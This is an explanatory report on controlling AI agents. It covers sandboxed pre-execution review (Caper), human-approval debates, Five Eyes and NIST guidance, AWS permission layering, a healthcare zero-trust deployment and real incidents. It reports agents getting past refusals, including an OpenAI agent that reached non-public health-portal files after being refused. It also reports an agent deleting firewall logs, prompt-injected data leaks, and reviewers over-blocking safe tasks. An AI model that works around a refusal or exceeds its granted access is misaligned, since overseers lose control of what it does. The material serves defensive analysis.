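An automatic reviewer that sees only a command has the same problem as a person reading an uninformative prompt. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox first. Caper gives the reviewer a short report of the files that changed and any attempted connections, then keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

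The test used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file, each paired with a safe task that had the same request and command. The same model acted as reviewer in each row.

| Information beyond the conversation and the command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

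Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the reviewer still blocked most of the safe tasks because it couldn't establish that they were safe. Claude Code's auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 3.9% of the safe ones. Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so these figures don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

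On another benchmark, SABER, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%. But the share of tasks completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%, as more tasks ended with the agent declining or pausing to ask. A trial run also can't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as an email to Carla. The email's text is already visible in the tool call, so the reviewer would mainly need to know which files the text came from.

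A refusal disrupts the work less if the agent can continue in another way. Claude Code, Codex and Caper tell the agent why they refused, so it can look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decision to the user. But *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can reach the same result by other means. For example, if the mail tool refuses to send Carla the budget, the assistant might put it in a folder she can open.

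### Whether a person must always be involved

Two US officials disagreed about human oversight of AI at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop to oversee AI as it pursues the goals people assign. He also wanted personal and law enforcement information to stay on agency networks. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict the tools' privileges and monitor them continuously while letting them work and report back.

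Phogat's position is strongest for irreversible actions. A later report would not retrieve a law enforcement file that an agent had already sent outside the agency. But hiring enough staff to approve every step would not fully answer Rojas, because Anthropic's testers were present for every prompt and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

An agency could require human approval for disclosures and other irreversible actions, and let agents with narrow permissions do routine work under monitoring. Anthropic makes a similar exception to its own default, recommending that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Ana's assistant could then read the project plan and write a draft without interrupting her, asking for approval once, before anything goes to Carla.

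## Guidance, deployment and incidents

Official advice would probably keep Ana's assistant away from the salary file, however carefully she reviewed its drafts. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). They include the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. They also note that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, and much of their guidance is about limiting what such agents can do.

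### What the agencies recommend

The agencies want each agent to be a separate principal with its own keys or certificates. An assistant that logs in as Ana, or shares an account with other agents, would not meet this standard. When an agent calls a service or another agent, the two should authenticate to each other.

An organisation should also keep a registry of its agents and the roles each may take. Because the registry soon goes out of date, the agencies recommend comparing it periodically with the agents that are running. The system should refuse any agent or key that is missing from the registry. The agencies also recommend a second registry for third-party components, and a list of approved tools that specifies names and versions.

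The guidance recommends limiting access to the exact resources, operations and period a task needs, with credentials that expire when the task ends. A central policy decision point should check every request, and an agent should supply fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. If an agent delegates privileges without separate approval, the delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

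A hypothetical example in the guidance shows why checking authorization only once is not enough. A company connects another firm's scheduling tool to an agent that handles support tickets, and grants the tool broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the tool. Because the agent still relies on the original authorization, the attacker can use account functions that should require a new check each time.

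In another example, someone outside the IT group asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent can write to the whole file system, so it deletes the logs. The agencies recommend narrower permissions and human review of any request to delete logs. They do not state the rule that an agent may take only those actions that both it and the requester are permitted to take. That rule would presumably have blocked this request without a reviewer.

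The guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations but doesn't rank them or report how well any work. Some rely on models, such as having a second agent check new tasks against policy. The agencies intend these as extra safeguards. They want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action.

### Advice, duties and combined data

These recommendations are not binding. CISA (2026) announced the document as joint guidance. The document ends with a disclaimer that the material is general and that the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

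Binding duties come from other rules, many of them older than AI agents. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) lists those in US health privacy law. Only authorized people or software programs may access electronic health records. The organisation must protect the data in transit, give notice of an unauthorized disclosure within 60 days, and be able to record and examine activity in the systems that hold the records. These duties apply whether a person or an agent opens a record, but the law doesn't specify how to meet them. A registry of agents could help a hospital show that only authorized programs had access, but the law as Maiti describes it doesn't require one.

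Neither the guidance nor these duties resolve the problem of combined data. The agencies observe only that a system holding prompts, company documents and secret keys together is attractive to attackers. This warns of theft but doesn't address what Ben can work out from two pay totals he is allowed to read. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, written for NIST, how data's sensitivity changes when an agent combines it and whether the user may see the result, but they did not answer. The closest binding rule is the US executive order on compilations, which covers only government information.

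ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that logs record what information an agent retrieved and that agents show where the main parts of an answer came from. This would help indirectly, because a rule against combining the pay totals with the staff list would need such a record.

### What NIST plans to demonstrate

Booth and colleagues wrote their paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which works with companies to build example security systems from commercial products. The paper proposed a project on identity and authorization for agents and drew more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the centre plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide. But on its own page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre still describes the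 project as potential and asks whether a demonstration would be the best way to address the problem. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use as the term for AI.

The demonstrations will follow ten principles from *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October. As Biometric Update summarizes them, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. People become involved when the stakes rise, and the agent cannot alter the record of its actions. The system also separates what an agent may do from what it decides to try.

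NIST's remedy for a confused deputy combines several of these principles: delegation, least privilege, separate policy, and deterministic access decisions, which always give the same answer for the same facts. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity program, said that standards are normally more mature when the centre starts this kind of work. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that he wants to start by identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated authority to them. He also warned against policies that exhaust people with requests for consent.

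NIST writes that organisations can now issue tightly scoped tokens that only one service will accept. But adopting a modern authorization system does not automatically narrow access, and roles with broad permissions remain common.

NIST and CISA also finished guidance on protecting tokens in September 2026, which covers their lifetimes, revocation and reuse after theft. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack that the guidance cites, in which foreign intruders forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The mail service in Ana's example would have the same weakness, because an attacker who stole the authorization service's signing key could forge a token that named any recipient and text and still passed the signature check.

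### What a cloud platform can enforce

Cloud customers can already buy several of the controls that the agencies recommend. The following account of those offered by Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies on the company's claims in its customer documentation.

Administrators can give agents roles separate from those of human staff, and company-wide policies help prevent an agent from taking on a human role. AWS then issues short-lived credentials, which can include a policy for that session alone. A permission boundary caps what each agent role may do. In simplified form,

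permitted calls = role ∩ permission boundary ∩ session policy

Suppose Ana's firm kept her files on AWS. The assistant's role might let it read any file in the project folder, while the boundary blocked all agents from salary files. The session policy for Carla's note could then allow only the project plan, so the assistant couldn't open the budget during that session even though its role allowed it. AWS can enforce the session policy, but someone still has to write it, which means deriving permissions from one sentence.

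Rules can also depend on the region, a tag, the time, and the network a request comes from. Like the attributes in NIST's zero trust design, these don't change when the assistant opens the budget unless the runtime reports the access, for example by changing a tag on the session.

AWS says it can put information about the user into an agent's token, so that the service receiving the token can apply that user's permissions without the agent holding the user's credentials. A database could use the same information to filter records before they reach the model. Many databases offer row-level security, which works like this:

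1. The agent sends a query, such as a request for all patients on a ward.
2. The database identifies the user from the token.
3. It adds a condition to the query that excludes every row the user may not read.
4. It returns only the remaining rows, and the runtime places them in the context window.

If the uncleared colleague asked the shared health agent for patient records, the agent would retrieve none. An injected instruction could not make the model reveal those records either, because the model would never have received them.

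Filtering by user doesn't limit what goes into Ana's note, because she is allowed to read every file. The session policy that lists only the plan works better because it filters by recipient.

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review also check individual calls, but they use a model, so they are better suited to reviewing calls that fixed rules like those in AWS already allow.

AWS places user-level tokens, permission boundaries and temporary privilege increases at the fourth level of a security maturity scale. This implies that customers can run agents without them, so the existence of these controls is little evidence of how many companies use them.

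### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Maiti describes applying zero trust limits to nine agents that a healthcare technology company used for its own work. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, with Claude as the model. Maiti is an executive at the health technology company Commure and also runs a security firm, so the account comes from someone with a stake in the design. It has four layers:

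1. A sandbox intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system, so a harmful command can't reach other agents' files or the host machine.
2. A separate program holds the passwords and keys. The agent sends it a request, and the program adds the right key and forwards the request.
3. Network rules let each agent contact only the destinations on its list.
4. The runtime records who sent each message and marks outside text as untrusted, and the agent's instructions tell the model not to obey that text.

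The first three layers work whatever the model writes. Maiti calls the fourth the most brittle, because it depends on the model following instructions.

According to the paper's abstract, the company deployed this design for its agents, but in a later section it is described as the current migration target. The agents ran on virtual machines that the company built from successively safer templates. The table compares those templates with the target.

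| Control | 3 February 2026 | 16 February | 9 March | Target design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored credentials | In shell settings | In files with restricted access | In files with restricted access | Held by a separate program |
| Outgoing connections | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Some filtering by site name, and logging | Listed destinations only |
| Isolation of the agent | None | None | Separate user accounts | Sandbox |
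| Protection against injected instructions | None | None | Written rules for the model | Rules, sender records and labels |

The machines did not always match their template. On 11 March, two days after the last one, an audit found four serious problems on three machines. One machine had 12 credentials in its shell settings and a file of stored credentials that any program could read. Another had a similar file, and a third exposed a key for the model service. The company fixed all four problems the same day, but four less serious findings remained open. The other six machines had nothing above low severity. This is good evidence for the agencies' advice to check what is actually running, since a list of intended settings would have missed these credentials.

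The auditor was also an agent and had remote access to all nine machines. It could not change the log of its own actions, but Maiti acknowledges that it was the most valuable target in the fleet. One proposed remedy is to separate the authority to look for problems from the authority to fix them.

Maiti reports a 90-day deployment, but the dated events cover only 36 days. The paper gives no rate of successful attacks before or after the changes, and no measure of how much work the agents completed. The audit shows that the company found and removed exposed credentials, but not that the four layers stopped an attack.

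The claim about attacks comes from comparing the design with eleven case studies in Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), and nobody repeated the attacks against the finished design. The abstract claims coverage of all eleven, and the main text claims direct protection against nine. The paper's list supports eight, because it describes one defence as partial, one case as outside the design's scope, and another as needing no defence.

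Some of the eight are doubtful too. The network rules let research agents contact GitHub, and the separate program would supply a valid key, so an injected instruction could make an agent publish private data there, as in the attack that Invariant Labs reported. The design also specifies little about which patient records an agent may read. Maiti warns that a manipulated agent could return unrestricted patient data from a database without row-level security, column limits and query auditing, but none of the four layers provides these controls.

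### Stolen tokens and a deleted database

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's sales chat product, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The tokens already gave access, so the attackers did not need to mislead a model. A chat product has to look up the person it is talking to and perhaps save a new contact, so a token that can also export a customer's other records grants more access than the product needs.

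Narrower tokens would each have exposed less, and a limit on the number of records per request would have slowed the copying. Binding the tokens to a private key would have made copies useless unless the thieves could also use the key. The token guidance that Help Net Security describes makes cloud providers responsible for protecting signing keys and issuing tokens securely, and customers responsible for reviewing the permissions they have granted. Both have to cooperate when they revoke access. A customer could therefore have limited the damage in its own account without controlling Salesloft's security.

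PocketOS's database was deleted in April 2026. The loss alone does not show whether a credential was too broad, a program misunderstood its task or another safeguard failed. Still, few tasks require the ability to delete a whole working database.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend human approval before an agent deletes critical records. An enforcement point could refuse the deletion unless the request carried a single-use approval for that database. Backups need separate credentials, or whoever can delete the database may also be able to delete the backups. These measures would limit the harm from a stolen credential or an agent's mistake.

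### Access after a refusal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public medical spending opened non-public files without permission. It had requested data from a portal run by the government agency Services Australia, which publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal refused the request and that the agent then found a way around the restriction.

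The reports don't explain how the agent got around the restriction, so it is unclear which check failed. The portal may have protected one page but left the files behind it open, or the agent may have exploited a software fault. Under complete mediation, the portal would check a visitor's authority for every file, including one requested by its exact address.

The excessive permission on OpenAI's side was probably the agent's freedom to keep trying requests against a live government website when its task called for reading public information. A list of permitted websites would not have helped if it included the portal, because the public and non-public files were in the same place. A tighter grant could have limited the agent to known public pages or stored copies of them. The runtime could also have treated the refusal as final and blocked further requests to the portal until a person had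 reviewed them. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly recommend automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that its models had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australian officials said the portal held aggregated statistics, which makes serious harm to patients less likely. Such harm is still possible because combining totals can reveal facts about one person, and the reports don't describe the files in enough detail to judge that risk.

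BOL News reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected it. An alert on either side for programs that continue after a refusal could have brought the access to a person's attention in June.
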